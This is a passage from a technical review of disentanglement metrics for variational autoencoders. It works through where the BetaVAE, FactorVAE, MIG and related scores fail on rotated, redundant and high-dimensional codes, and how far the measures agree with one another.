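Locatello and colleagues found on Cars3D that a good seed with a poor regularisation strength often beat a bad seed with a good strength. Researchers who report only their best run can therefore make a method look better by training it more times. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The expected best score is about 79% from five runs and 88% from 50 runs, so two teams could report results nine points apart for the same method.

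Kim and Mnih's results on dSprites contain a gap of this size. The best run of their β-VAE with β = 4 had a FactorVAE score about 0.08 above the model's average, nearly as much as the FactorVAE model's lead of 0.09 in average score. Their main comparison avoids the problem because it uses averages.

A paper that compares methods should report the average or median over all seeds, the spread, and the number of runs, including any that failed. Even then, small gains are hard to establish. With ten seeds per method and a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a five-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

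### Names, direction and current use

Some papers, like Kim and Mnih's, call these accuracies error rates, so a reader may need to look for a baseline to tell whether higher scores are better. With five factors, a code that carries no information should have an accuracy of about 20%, or an error rate of about 80%.

The names also vary. Some papers call the two scores Z-diff and Z-min Variance. Chen and colleagues call the BetaVAE score "the Higgins' metric", and Fil and colleagues often call it "the disentanglement metric".

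Kim and Mnih cite the β-VAE paper as "Higgins et al. (2016)", as do Fil and colleagues, although it appeared at a conference in 2017. The earlier version of the score comes from a different paper that does date from 2016, so a reader who goes by the year alone could implement the wrong test.

Both scores are still in use, as recent papers on L-VAE, structured coupling and soft-constrained optimisation show. The paper on soft-constrained optimisation misdescribes the FactorVAE score, so readers comparing its numbers with older ones should check which procedure its code follows.

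## When does an entangled representation still score well?

Both scores can reach 100% for a representation in which every latent dimension mixes several factors. They depend on which dimensions change least when the tester fixes a factor, not on how much those dimensions still change. The FactorVAE score corrects the missing-factor fault but not this one.

### Rotated codes

The earlier rotation of two independent factors is a simple case. If the factors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same distribution and a variance of 1, rotating them by an angle θ gives

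$$z_1 = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2, \qquad z_2 = -\sin\theta\, v_1 + \cos\theta\, v_2.$$

Each dimension has an overall variance of 1, so normalising changes nothing. If the tester fixes $v_1$, only $v_2$ still varies, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_1) = \sin^2\theta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z_2) = \cos^2\theta.$$

For any θ below 45°, $z_1$ has the smaller variance when $v_1$ is fixed. Fixing $v_2$ instead swaps the two variances, so $z_2$ has the smaller one. The vote table therefore predicts the right factor every time, and the FactorVAE score is 100%. Sampling noise doesn't change this, because both dimensions vary only through the factor that isn't fixed, so the ratio of the smaller variance to the larger is $\tan^2\theta$ in every batch.

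The BetaVAE score is also 100%. If the images in each pair share $v_1$ and their values of $v_2$ differ by δ on average, the classifier's input is $d = (\delta\sin\theta,\ \delta\cos\theta)$. A classifier that outputs $d_2 - d_1$ for the first factor and $d_1 - d_2$ for the second is always right, since $\cos\theta$ is larger than $\sin\theta$.

At exactly 45°, the two dimensions change equally whichever factor the tester fixes. Neither classifier can then distinguish the factors, so both scores fall to chance.

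| Angle θ | Share of $z_1$'s variance due to $v_2$ | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 100% |
| 15° | 7% | 100% |
| 30° | 25% | 100% |
| 40° | 41% | 100% |
| 44° | 48% | 100% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% (chance) |

Past 45°, the scores return to 100%, with the dimensions' roles swapped. By the working definition of disentanglement, the code at 44° is almost as entangled as possible, yet both scores are the same as for a perfectly disentangled code.

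Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a code should not be penalised for rotation, because a rotated version of a perfect code still keeps the factors independent. They argue that a good measure should identify the right viewpoint before scoring the code, and add that existing measures fail to do this because each factor affects several dimensions after the rotation. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores fail in an odder way, since they neither stay at 100% at 45°, as a measure that tolerated rotation would, nor drop gradually from the start, as one that penalised it would.

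### What the FactorVAE score compares

The same reasoning applies to any code that adds up independent factors. Suppose that the factors have a variance of 1 and that dimension $j$ is $z_j = \sum_k a_{jk} v_k$. The share of its variance that comes from factor $k$ is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{a_{jk}^2}{\sum_i a_{ji}^2}.$$

Fixing factor $k$ removes the share $r_{jk}$ of dimension $j$'s variance and leaves a normalised variance of $1 - r_{jk}$. The vote therefore goes to the dimension with the largest $r_{jk}$. With large enough batches, the FactorVAE score is 100% whenever this dimension is different for each factor, however small the largest shares are.

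With only two factors, the shares in each dimension add up to 1, so the dimension with the largest share of one factor has the smallest share of the other. No dimension can have the largest share of both unless every dimension mixes them in the same proportion, so almost any two-factor code scores 100%. With three or more factors, one dimension can have the largest share of two of them, so some mixtures get a lower FactorVAE score.

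Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a mixture of three factors that it doesn't catch:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= 0.5\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 + 0.5\,v_3\\
c_2 &= 0.4\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 + 0.5\,v_3\\
c_3 &= 0.4\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3
\end{aligned}$$

The factors were independent standard bell curves. Using 10,000 votes from batches of 128, they calculated a FactorVAE score of 1. The shares explain why:

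| Dimension | Share from $v_1$ | Share from $v_2$ | Share from $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | **37.9%** | 24.2% | 37.9% |
| $c_2$ | 24.2% | **37.9%** | 37.9% |
| $c_3$ | 23.5% | 23.5% | **52.9%** |

The winner in each column is in bold, and the three winners are different. But $c_1$ depends on $v_3$ exactly as much as on $v_1$, the factor that the vote table assigns to it. The score compares dimensions within a column, while the working definition of disentanglement applies to each dimension's row, where one share should be large and the rest close to zero.

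In another of their examples, one dimension responds only to the first factor, another only to the second, and a third to both. They report that both scores equal 1 however little information the first two dimensions carry. This holds if nothing else affects those two dimensions, because fixing a factor then keeps the matching dimension constant. The scores would be the same even if the third dimension carried nearly all the information. The only safeguard is the rule for removing collapsed dimensions, which might discard the first two if they varied little enough.

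### Mixing neighbouring factors

Carbonneau and colleagues tested many measures on codes that they built by formula, which avoids any doubt about what a trained network has learned. In one test, they gradually blended each factor with its neighbour:

$$z_j = (1-\alpha)\,v_j + \alpha\,v_{j-1},$$

with the first dimension borrowing from the last factor. At α = 0 the code is perfect. At α = 0.5, every dimension is an even mixture of two factors.

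The BetaVAE score was still perfect at α = 0.5. Fixing a factor reduces the differences in two neighbouring dimensions, and each factor has its own pair, so a linear classifier can identify the factor. The FactorVAE score is somewhat stricter. At α = 0.4, each dimension gets 69% of its variance from its own factor, so in the ideal case every vote is right. At α = 0.5, two dimensions tie whenever a factor is fixed, so each dimension receives votes equally from two factors and the score should drop to about 50%. Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that measures of this family consistently give high scores to imperfect codes.

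The same insensitivity can be an advantage. A separate test blended each dimension of a perfect code with random noise instead of another factor. Both scores stayed high, while measures based on mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) fell quickly. A noisy dimension that tracks only scale still represents no other factor, so a measure of modularity should tolerate the noise. However, small and large changes in the wrong dimension are equally harmless to these scores, whether noise or another factor causes them.

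### Lucky dimensions in large codes

Researchers designed both scores for codes of about ten dimensions, but *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) applied them to codes of 1,000 dimensions. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. Negative-free methods do this without also pushing the codes of different images apart, and they usually need hundreds of dimensions to train well.

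The paper illustrates the problem with two factors, $v_0$ and $v_1$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The code is

$$c_0 = \tfrac{1}{3}v_0 + \tfrac{2}{3}v_1, \qquad c_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}v_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}v_1, \qquad c_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0 + v_1) \text{ for all other } i.$$

No dimension is close to tracking a single factor. The paper compares the raw variances and finds a perfect FactorVAE score, but it leaves out the normalisation that the real procedure requires. Adding it doesn't change the outcome. Each factor has a variance of 1/4, so fixing $v_0$ gives:

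| Dimension | Variance with $v_0$ fixed | Overall variance | Normalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 1/9 | 5/36 | 4/5 |
| $c_1$ | 1/36 | 5/36 | 1/5 |
| All others | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The vote goes to $c_1$. When the tester fixes $v_1$ instead, $c_0$ and $c_1$ swap roles and the vote goes to $c_0$. The FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores are both 100%. The paper calls such a dimension "lucky", since one for each factor is enough to get this score and the rest of the code has no effect.

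In a second example, $c_0 = v_0$, $c_1 = v_1$, and the other 998 dimensions again equal the average. Both scores are perfect here too, and the paper's objection is that most of the code is entangled. This case is more debatable, because anyone who has the labels can find the two disentangled dimensions and ignore the rest. The paper itself proposes a separate measure for the best subset of a large code.

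The paper also scored an encoder with random weights on dSprites. The table compares it with trained encoders, with standard deviations across seeds after "±". DIP-VAE-II and β-TCVAE are VAE variants that discourage dependence between latent dimensions, and BYOL is a contrastive method that uses no negative pairs.

| Encoder | Dimensions | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,000 | 82.7 | 61.4 |
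| DIP-VAE-II | 10 | 81.5 ± 4.9 | 58.6 ± 7.6 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 82.3 ± 7.6 | 65.8 ± 9.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 10 | 86.7 ± 2.4 | 76.6 ± 7.8 |
| BYOL | 1,000 | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |

The random encoder scored higher than DIP-VAE-II, but by less than the spread between seeds, and DIP-VAE-II had the lowest scores of the six VAE methods in this comparison. It is therefore fairer to say that the random encoder matched a weak trained model than that it beat one. This is still a serious problem for the scores, because the random encoder had learned nothing.

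### Why more dimensions help

A perfect FactorVAE score needs a different winning dimension for each factor, and this is more likely to happen by accident in a large code. Suppose that each of five factors had its winner chosen at random. The chance that all five winners differ is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{4}\left(1 - \frac{i}{D}\right),$$

which is 30% for $D = 10$ dimensions and 99% for $D = 1{,}000$. Where two factors share a winner, the table can predict only one of them. On average, the score would be about 82% with ten dimensions and 99.8% with 1,000.

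A real random encoder does much worse than this, partly because many dimensions are nearly tied and the one that varies least changes from batch to batch. But a large code also helps because the vote table makes one prediction per dimension, so it can learn up to 1,000 predictions instead of ten. One dimension might vary least when the sprite is far to the left and another when it is far to the right, and the table can assign both to x-position. The BetaVAE classifier benefits similarly because, with five factors, it has 5,000 weights instead of 50.

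Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the random encoder's scores. The paper used disentanglement_lib, which tests on fresh examples, so chance patterns in the training votes wouldn't raise the scores. The random encoder does respond differently to different factors, even though it doesn't separate them.

BYOL's results give some further evidence that the number of dimensions affects the FactorVAE score. The researchers kept only the two most disentangled dimensions for each factor, which reduced the code from 1,000 dimensions to ten. The FactorVAE score fell from 91.6 to 79.2 on dSprites, even though the paper's own measure of disentanglement rose from 31.3 to 53.7. The score also fell on SmallNORB, from 81.0 to 65.6, but barely changed on 3D Shapes (82.5 to 83.0). Removing dimensions also removes information about the factors, so the falls may not be due to size alone.

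The scores are safer for comparing encoders with the same number of dimensions. When the numbers differ, the comparison also needs the score of an untrained copy of each encoder as a baseline.

### Copies of a factor

An encoder may also store the same factor more than once. In the earlier simulated codes, clean copies did not lower either score. Researchers disagree about whether copies should lower a code's score.

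Carbonneau and colleagues regard modularity as more important in practice than compactness, because many useful factors don't fit in a single dimension. Their examples are orientation, stored as a sine and a cosine; a light source, which has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity; and a speaker's voice, which even experts can't fully break down into separate properties. They also cite an argument that redundancy makes training easier, because it allows many equivalent solutions.

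Sepliarskaia and colleagues disagree. They consider a dataset of rectangles with length $x$ and width $y$, encoded as $(x, x^2, y, y^3)$. Each dimension responds to one factor, but each factor changes two dimensions. In their view, a good measure should reflect both how many factors each dimension responds to and how many dimensions each factor changes.

*Relevance Factor VAE* likewise treats redundancy as a fault that the FactorVAE score misses. It reports perfect FactorVAE scores on a set of synthetic faces with four factors for an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE model, although they used eight, six and seven dimensions respectively. The paper suggests that the surplus dimensions were redundant or shared between factors. But one factor was the identity of 50 people, which could reasonably need several dimensions, so the surplus alone doesn't prove that the codes were bad.

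The case against copies is much stronger when the copies are mixed. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, designed what they call a redundancy attack. They took a code $z$ with $n$ dimensions and attached a scrambled version of it:

$$\tilde z = \begin{pmatrix} z \\ \alpha U z + \varepsilon \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = I - \frac{2}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

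Here ε is random noise, α sets the strength of the attack, and the matrix $U$ mixes every dimension with all the others. If the original code was disentangled, half of the new code stays disentangled and the other half is a noisy mixture.

They applied the attack to their best β-VAE and β-TCVAE models on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Neither the BetaVAE score nor the FactorVAE score detected it at any strength they tried. The original dimensions still have the largest share of each factor, so the FactorVAE votes still go to them, and the BetaVAE linear classifier can give the attached dimensions zero weight.

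Something similar may happen during ordinary training. Tokui and Sato found that FactorVAE models tended to spread information about a factor across several dimensions, even when no other single dimension held much of it. They suspect that the network that estimates total correlation during FactorVAE training detects dependence between pairs of dimensions but misses dependence among many. They trained each model eight times and kept the best half of the runs for each measure, so their comparison of training methods is less reliable than the result of the attack.

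Mahon and colleagues also found that much of the information in FactorVAE models lay outside the best single dimension. These are averages over five test sets from dSprites:

| Accuracy in predicting the factor | x-position | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its one matched dimension | 34% | 40% | 50% |
| From the whole code, linear classifier | 63% | 47% | 48% |
| From the whole code, neural network | 91% | 99% | 99.6% |

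The linear classifier's results suggest that for size and shape, much of the gap comes from the network's use of nonlinear patterns. For x-position, using the other dimensions nearly doubled even a linear classifier's accuracy. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from the average FactorVAE score of about 0.82 in Kim and Mnih's comparison.

### Reversing the FactorVAE score

The closest thing to a repaired FactorVAE score is the reversed version from *Relevance Factor VAE*, in which the tester varies one factor and votes for the dimension with the largest variance. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, lists it as "Z-max Variance". The evidence in its favour comes mainly from results like these, on the dSprites images that show ellipses:

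| Model | FactorVAE score | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 97.2% | 53.2% |
| β-VAE | 75.3% | 70.2% |
| FactorVAE | 100.0% | 80.6% |
| Relevance Factor VAE | 100.0% | 95.4% |

The ordinary VAE did far better than the β-VAE on the original score but worse on the reversed version. It also did worse on a separate measure from Eastwood and Williams, scoring 0.32 to the β-VAE's 0.56. The new score also favoured the new model introduced in the same paper, as the scores in both original papers did.

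Reversing the procedure doesn't solve the problem of rotated codes. If each dimension is a sum of independent factors, varying only factor $k$ gives dimension $j$ a normalised variance of $r_{jk}$. The dimension with the largest $r_{jk}$ also has the smallest $1 - r_{jk}$, so both versions choose the same dimension. The rotated code, the lucky dimensions and the three-factor mixture from Sepliarskaia and colleagues would all still score 100%.

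The two versions can differ when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the earlier example of rotation dimensions that follow each shape's symmetry, fixing orientation removed only a third of the variance, because the shape still varied, but varying orientation alone would produce the full variance. Differences in scale may also have contributed to the results for ellipses, because *Relevance Factor VAE* describes both versions without the normalisation step.

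Carbonneau and colleagues tested the reversed version and found more problems. *Relevance Factor VAE* had argued that this version would also detect redundancy, but it gave a perfect 1.0 to codes with two or four copies of each factor. It also scored a perfect code below 1 when the dataset had 20,000 examples, because it needs denser coverage. With eight factors in ten ranges each, fixing seven of them means choosing among $10^7$ combinations. The score also fell when the tester measured only some of the factors, because the unmeasured ones kept varying when they should have been fixed. The original FactorVAE score handled that last case well.

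### Replacements and a simple addition

Other researchers gave up on votes and used mutual information. Each of their proposals fixes some of the failures above, at a price:

- UniBound, from Tokui and Sato, takes the information that the best dimension holds about a factor and subtracts what all the other dimensions hold together. It fell sharply under the redundancy attack. It would also give roughly zero for an angle stored as a sine and a cosine, because neither half holds more than the other.
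- 3CharM, from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, finds the cleanest dimension for each factor and measures how much more it reveals about that factor than about any other. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a measure with the same formula, under the name DCIMIG. It ignored clean copies, but noise lowered it quickly, and it gave only 0.6 to angles stored as sines and cosines.
- MED, from *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, averages over all the dimensions how exclusively each one informs about a single factor. It gave the random encoder 3.8 and DIP-VAE-II 14.7, which is the right order. For the code with lucky dimensions, the paper calculates 30.7%, using natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, which would put the scale between 0 and 1 for two factors, the result is 0.

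Carbonneau and colleagues advise using the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and related scores "with great caution", partly because these scores don't produce a table of how strongly each dimension depends on each factor. Without that table, it is hard to diagnose a poor result or check a good one.

The FactorVAE procedure calculates the smallest normalised variance, which would reveal much of the mixing, but then discards the value. Averaged over many batches, it is 0 for a perfect code, $\sin^2\theta$ for the rotated one and 0.2 for the lucky dimensions. For the mixture from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, it is 0.62, 0.62 and 0.47 for the three factors. A tester could report this average for each factor beside the score without further measurements. High values would need some interpretation, because noise and the symmetry of a square also raise the variance. The average also would not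 reveal the redundancy attack, where the winning dimensions are clean and the mixing is in the others.

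## Do the two scores agree with each other and with other measures?

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores tend to rank trained models in a similar order, but they don't agree closely enough for one to replace the other. Their agreement with measures that are constructed differently varies by dataset, and some codes score 100% on both but zero on another measure.

### The direct comparison on dSprites

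Kim and Mnih compared the two scores on dSprites as a sanity check on their new one. They reported three correlation coefficients, each of which can run from −1 to 1:

| Coefficient | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | The scores themselves, against a straight line | 0.404 |
| Spearman | The models' ranks, against a straight line | 0.444 |
| Kendall | Pairs of models in the same order, minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs | 0.310 |

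They called this correlation "fairly high", but a straight-line prediction from one score explains only 16% of the variance in the other (the square of the Pearson coefficient). On the standard definition, a Kendall coefficient of 0.310 means that the two scores put about 65% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties, and disagree on roughly one pair in three. Their description of the coefficient as the proportion of pairs in the same order would mean that the scores disagreed on most pairs. The reported p-value of 0.000 rules out chance as an explanation for the correlation, but it doesn't measure the correlation's strength.

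Suppose a researcher trains ten models and keeps the one with the highest BetaVAE score. If both scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.404, the chosen model's FactorVAE score should average about 0.62 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher chose by FactorVAE score instead, it should average about 1.54 above.

The missing-factor fault probably accounts for some of the disagreement. If there were four factors, and equal numbers of ideal codes captured one, two, three and all four of them, the formulas given earlier would still give a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between the two scores. But if every code captured either three factors or four, the BetaVAE score would be 100% for all of them and couldn't rank them. Many dSprites models are close to this second case, because they capture position and scale but capture the other factors less well.

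### Consistency and restrictiveness

Locatello and colleagues divide measures of disentanglement into interventional and observational ones. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are both interventional, because the tester controls the factors, for instance by holding one fixed. For an observational measure, the tester takes an ordinary sample of labelled images and estimates how strongly each latent dimension is related to each factor.

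Shu and colleagues, whose distinction between encoder-based and generator-based definitions came up earlier, also named two properties that an intervention can test:

- Consistency means that fixing a factor fixes its dimension. If a tester draws many sprites of the same scale and lets everything else vary, the dimension for scale should stay constant.
- Restrictiveness means that changing a factor changes only its dimension. If a heart moves to the right and nothing else about it changes, the dimension for x-position should change and the others should not.

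Both scores test consistency, but only in a relative form, because no dimension has to stay constant.

Locatello and colleagues point out that the two properties are equivalent when the factors are independent and no hidden cause affects several of them. If a dimension stays constant whenever scale is fixed, no other factor affects it. Changing x-position alone therefore leaves it unchanged, as restrictiveness requires. The argument also works in reverse.

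However, it assumes that every dimension belongs to some factor. The earlier code, which has a clean dimension for each of two factors and a third dimension that mixes them, gets 100% on both scores. But changing either factor also changes the third dimension, so the code as a whole isn't restrictive.

The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), from Suter and colleagues (2019), is the third interventional measure in the study. The tester fixes one factor, changes others, and records the largest shift in the code. The tester then averages these shifts over the values of the fixed factor, divides the average by the largest shift with nothing fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means the other factors had no effect on the code.

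Locatello and colleagues class the IRS as a test of restrictiveness, so in theory it should agree with the other two. In their results it didn't agree strongly with either, and they suspect this is because of how it is computed. One possible reason is that the IRS uses the largest shift, so a single badly encoded image can lower it considerably, while having little effect on an average over 64 pairs.

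### The observational measures

Observational measures first build a table of how strongly each dimension is related to each factor. They then condense the table into one number, typically by comparing the largest entry in a row or column with the others.

The best known is the mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced. Let $I(z_j; v_k)$ be the mutual information between dimension $j$ and factor $k$, and let $H(v_k)$ be the factor's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify its value. If $j_k$ is the dimension with the most information about factor $k$, then

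$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \ne j_k} I(z_j; v_k)\Big).$$

For each factor, the score takes the difference between the most information that any dimension holds about it and the second most, then divides that difference by the most that any dimension could hold. Chen and colleagues averaged these gaps rather than the largest values alone because the gap also shrinks when several dimensions share a factor, as happens when a code is rotated or stores the same factor twice.

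Three others appear in the study:

- Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues (2018), also takes a gap for each factor, but between the two dimensions that best predict the factor on their own with a linear model.
- DCI Disentanglement, the measure from Eastwood and Williams, uses a model that predicts each factor from the whole code. It is 1 if each dimension matters for predicting only one factor and 0 if each matters equally for all of them, and dimensions that matter more get more weight. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and the other two have measures of their own.)
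- Modularity, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), compares each dimension's mutual information with its strongest factor and with the rest. It is highest when each dimension has information about one factor only.

MIG and SAP compare the dimensions that hold a given factor, so they measure compactness. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity compare the factors that a given dimension holds, so they measure modularity (also called disentanglement, following Eastwood and Williams). Locatello and colleagues also put the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and the IRS in this second group.

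### How closely do the seven measures agree?

Locatello and colleagues compared how all seven measures ranked the models in their large study. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed particularly well, as did MIG and DCI Disentanglement. All the measures except Modularity and, in part, the IRS were strongly correlated on the original dSprites and on the versions with random colours and *The Scream*. The correlations were mild on the noisy version and the four other datasets.

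This looks more favourable than the comparison by Kim and Mnih, although both used dSprites. A correlation depends on how much the models differ, as well as on the measures. Suppose each of two scores equals a model's true quality plus its own random error, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5^2} = 0.5.$$

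If quality varies by 15 points instead, it is 225/250, or 0.9, with the same scores. Locatello and colleagues used six training methods, each over a deliberately wide range of settings, so their models probably differed more in quality. They also fitted the BetaVAE classifier with a standard solver, which should have removed some of the error.

The agreement in the second pair, MIG and DCI Disentanglement, is surprising because only MIG measures compactness. MIG should agree best with SAP, which uses the same kind of gap. When Locatello and colleagues applied the second step of each measure to one shared table, MIG, SAP and DCI's completeness measure agreed strongly, and DCI Disentanglement agreed with them less. Much of the original agreement between MIG and DCI Disentanglement therefore came from the first step. In that step, SAP's linear models gave many small but non-zero entries to dimensions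 with little connection to a factor, which Locatello and colleagues suspect came from spurious correlations and difficulties in fitting the models.

The method used for the first step can even change which factors appear more entangled in a single model. For one model trained on 3D Shapes, these were object colour and size when measured with decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour when measured with mutual information.

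Modularity's poor agreement with the other measures may come from its formula, which gives every dimension equal weight and divides by the dimension's highest mutual information with any factor. A dimension that shares 0.02 bits with each of two factors therefore lowers the score as much as one that shares 2 bits with each. DCI Disentanglement would give the 0.02-bit dimension almost no weight.

Even a well-correlated pair can disagree completely about particular models. Locatello and colleagues show two from 3D Shapes whose latent traversals look about equally disentangled:

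| Model | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I model on MIG but clearly lower on DCI Disentanglement, and Locatello and colleagues thought that the DIP-VAE-I model might look slightly better by eye. They looked specifically for models on which the measures disagreed, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. The earlier test of choosing settings is more representative. In that test, a setting chosen using one measure lost much of its advantage when the result was scored with a different one. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise warn that correlated measures need not select the same model, and that the correlation found on simple datasets doesn't hold on more complex and realistic ones.

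### Codes on which the measures part

Suppose a code stores each factor in two identical dimensions. Both scores are 100%, as the earlier simulated codes showed.

For MIG, take the six scales in dSprites, which have an entropy of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Each copy reveals the scale completely, so the contribution from scale is

$$\frac{2.58 - 2.58}{2.58} = 0.$$

The same happens for every other factor, so MIG is 0. SAP is also 0, since the two best dimensions predict equally well.

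A less extreme version could easily arise in practice. If an ideal code stored orientation as a sine and a cosine, and the four other dSprites factors in one dimension each, orientation would contribute nothing to MIG, which would be 0.80, while both scores would still be 100%. The lower MIG is justified only if duplication is a fault, which researchers dispute.

MIG, however, doesn't penalise a dimension for holding several factors. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a single dimension stores both as $z = 4v_1 + v_2$, with all other dimensions collapsed. Every pair of values gives a different $z$, so this dimension determines both factors, and the collapsed dimensions carry no information about either. MIG is therefore 1, although the only active dimension entangles the two factors.

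The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores disagree about this code. The codes of the two images in a pair differ by 1.25 on average if the images share $v_1$, and by 5 if they share $v_2$. A linear classifier can separate these cases by the size of the difference, so with enough pairs the BetaVAE score is 100%. The FactorVAE vote always goes to the one active dimension, so the FactorVAE score is 50%, the same as chance.

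| Measure | Two copies of each factor | Two factors in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 100% | 100% |
| FactorVAE score | 100% | 50% (chance) |
| MIG | 0 | 1 |
| DCI Disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 |

These are ideal values that exclude estimation error and collapsed dimensions. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity agree with the FactorVAE score on both codes, while MIG gives the opposite result for each.

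The rotated codes from the previous section are a stronger argument for MIG, because nobody defends a dimension that is nearly an even mixture of two factors. Chen and colleagues remark that both scores can be loosely read as measuring how much the uncertainty about $z$ falls once a factor is known. For dimensions that add up independent, normally distributed factors, the connection with the FactorVAE score is exact. In the earlier notation, where $1 - r_{jk}$ is the normalised variance that remains in dimension $j$ when the tester fixes factor $k$, the mutual information is

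$$I(z_j; v_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r_{jk}).$$

The dimension with the smallest variance, which gets the FactorVAE vote, is therefore the one with the most mutual information, written $j_k$ in the MIG formula. The vote records only which dimension this is, while MIG measures how much more mutual information it has than the second-highest dimension.

When two factors are rotated by an angle θ below 45°, this lead is $\log_2(\cot\theta)$ bits:

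| Angle θ | Gap in mutual information | BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 3.51 bits | 100% |
| 15° | 1.90 bits | 100% |
| 30° | 0.79 bits | 100% |
| 44° | 0.05 bits | 100% |
| 45° | 0 bits | 50% (chance) |

The gap shrinks steadily as the factors mix, while both scores stay at 100% until the last row. (The table gives the gap in bits because continuous factors have no finite entropy to divide by.)

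### Is MIG less arbitrary?

Chen and colleagues objected that classifier-based measures "tend to be ad-hoc and sensitive to hyperparameters". They presented MIG as an alternative that needs no classifier, is unbiased for all hyperparameter settings, and applies to any type of latent variable whose mutual information can be estimated.

The complaint about settings is justified for the BetaVAE score but weaker against the FactorVAE score, which is generally less sensitive to settings. The complaint that the scores are ad hoc is harder to answer, because classification accuracy depends on the task the tester sets, whereas mutual information has a meaning outside this test.

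But researchers estimate the mutual information in different ways. Chen and colleagues used the encoder's full distribution for every image in the dataset. Locatello and colleagues used only the means for 10,000 images and sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins.

The number of bins can change MIG a lot. In the example of $z = 4v_1 + v_2$, 20 equal bins keep all 16 values of $z$ apart, and MIG is 1. With four equal bins, each bin contains all the codes with one value of $v_1$, so the binned dimension gives complete information about $v_1$ but none about $v_2$, and MIG falls to 0.5.

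The choice between means and full distributions matters too. Suppose the means in the dimension for scale have a variance of 0.9 over the dataset, and the encoder adds noise with a variance of 0.1. A sampled value can then carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{0.9}{0.1}\right) \approx 1.66 \text{ bits}$$

about the scale, out of 2.58. Scale can contribute no more than 0.64 to MIG under the original method, but could contribute the full 1 if the tester uses the means. Two papers that both report "MIG" may therefore have measured different things, much as two papers can report BetaVAE scores with different values of $L$.

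MIG also depends on the list of factors, as the two scores do. Chen and colleagues left shape out of their dSprites evaluation and treated it as noise. They introduced both MIG and a new training method, β-TCVAE, which beat β-VAE and matched FactorVAE on MIG. This first comparison of models therefore calls for the same caution as the first comparisons with the two older scores.

MIG's real advantage over them is that it responds gradually to mixing. It doesn't free the tester from choosing settings.

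### Is agreement evidence that a score is valid?

The correlation between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores is weak evidence that either is valid, because they are too similar. Both use the same encoder means and fix one factor at a time, and neither requires the fixed factor's dimension to stay constant. They agree perfectly on the code rotated by 44°, but both are wrong by the working definition. Agreement between measures that fail in different ways would be stronger evidence.

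For that reason, agreement between the FactorVAE score and MIG deserves more weight. Even so, it could arise without either measure detecting any mixing. If an ideal code leaves out $m$ of $K$ factors, each missing factor contributes 0 to MIG and each of the others contributes 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{K-m}{K}.$$

This is the same as the FactorVAE score for that code. If a set of models differed only in how many factors they captured, the two measures would correlate perfectly, even though none of the models was entangled. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much any of these measures reflects the amount of information in a code rather than its arrangement.

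Correlations between measures also may not hold beyond the kinds of code that VAEs learn. The models in the large study tended either to match each factor to one dimension or to mix many factors across many dimensions, and seldom spread one factor cleanly over several dimensions. Measures of compactness and modularity behave alike on the first two kinds of code, so they could agree across thousands of VAEs and still disagree on an encoder that learns another kind.

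Codes built by formula are a better test, and both scores have clear failures on them. For trained models, Locatello and colleagues recommend applying the second step of DCI Disentanglement to a table computed from decision trees or mutual information, and ideally to both tables. Either table can also help interpret a BetaVAE or FactorVAE score. For example, if the FactorVAE score is high and MIG is low, the code may contain clean copies, an angle stored in two dimensions, or a real mixture of factors, and the table can help distinguish these cases.

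## Does a high score mean that people can understand the representation?

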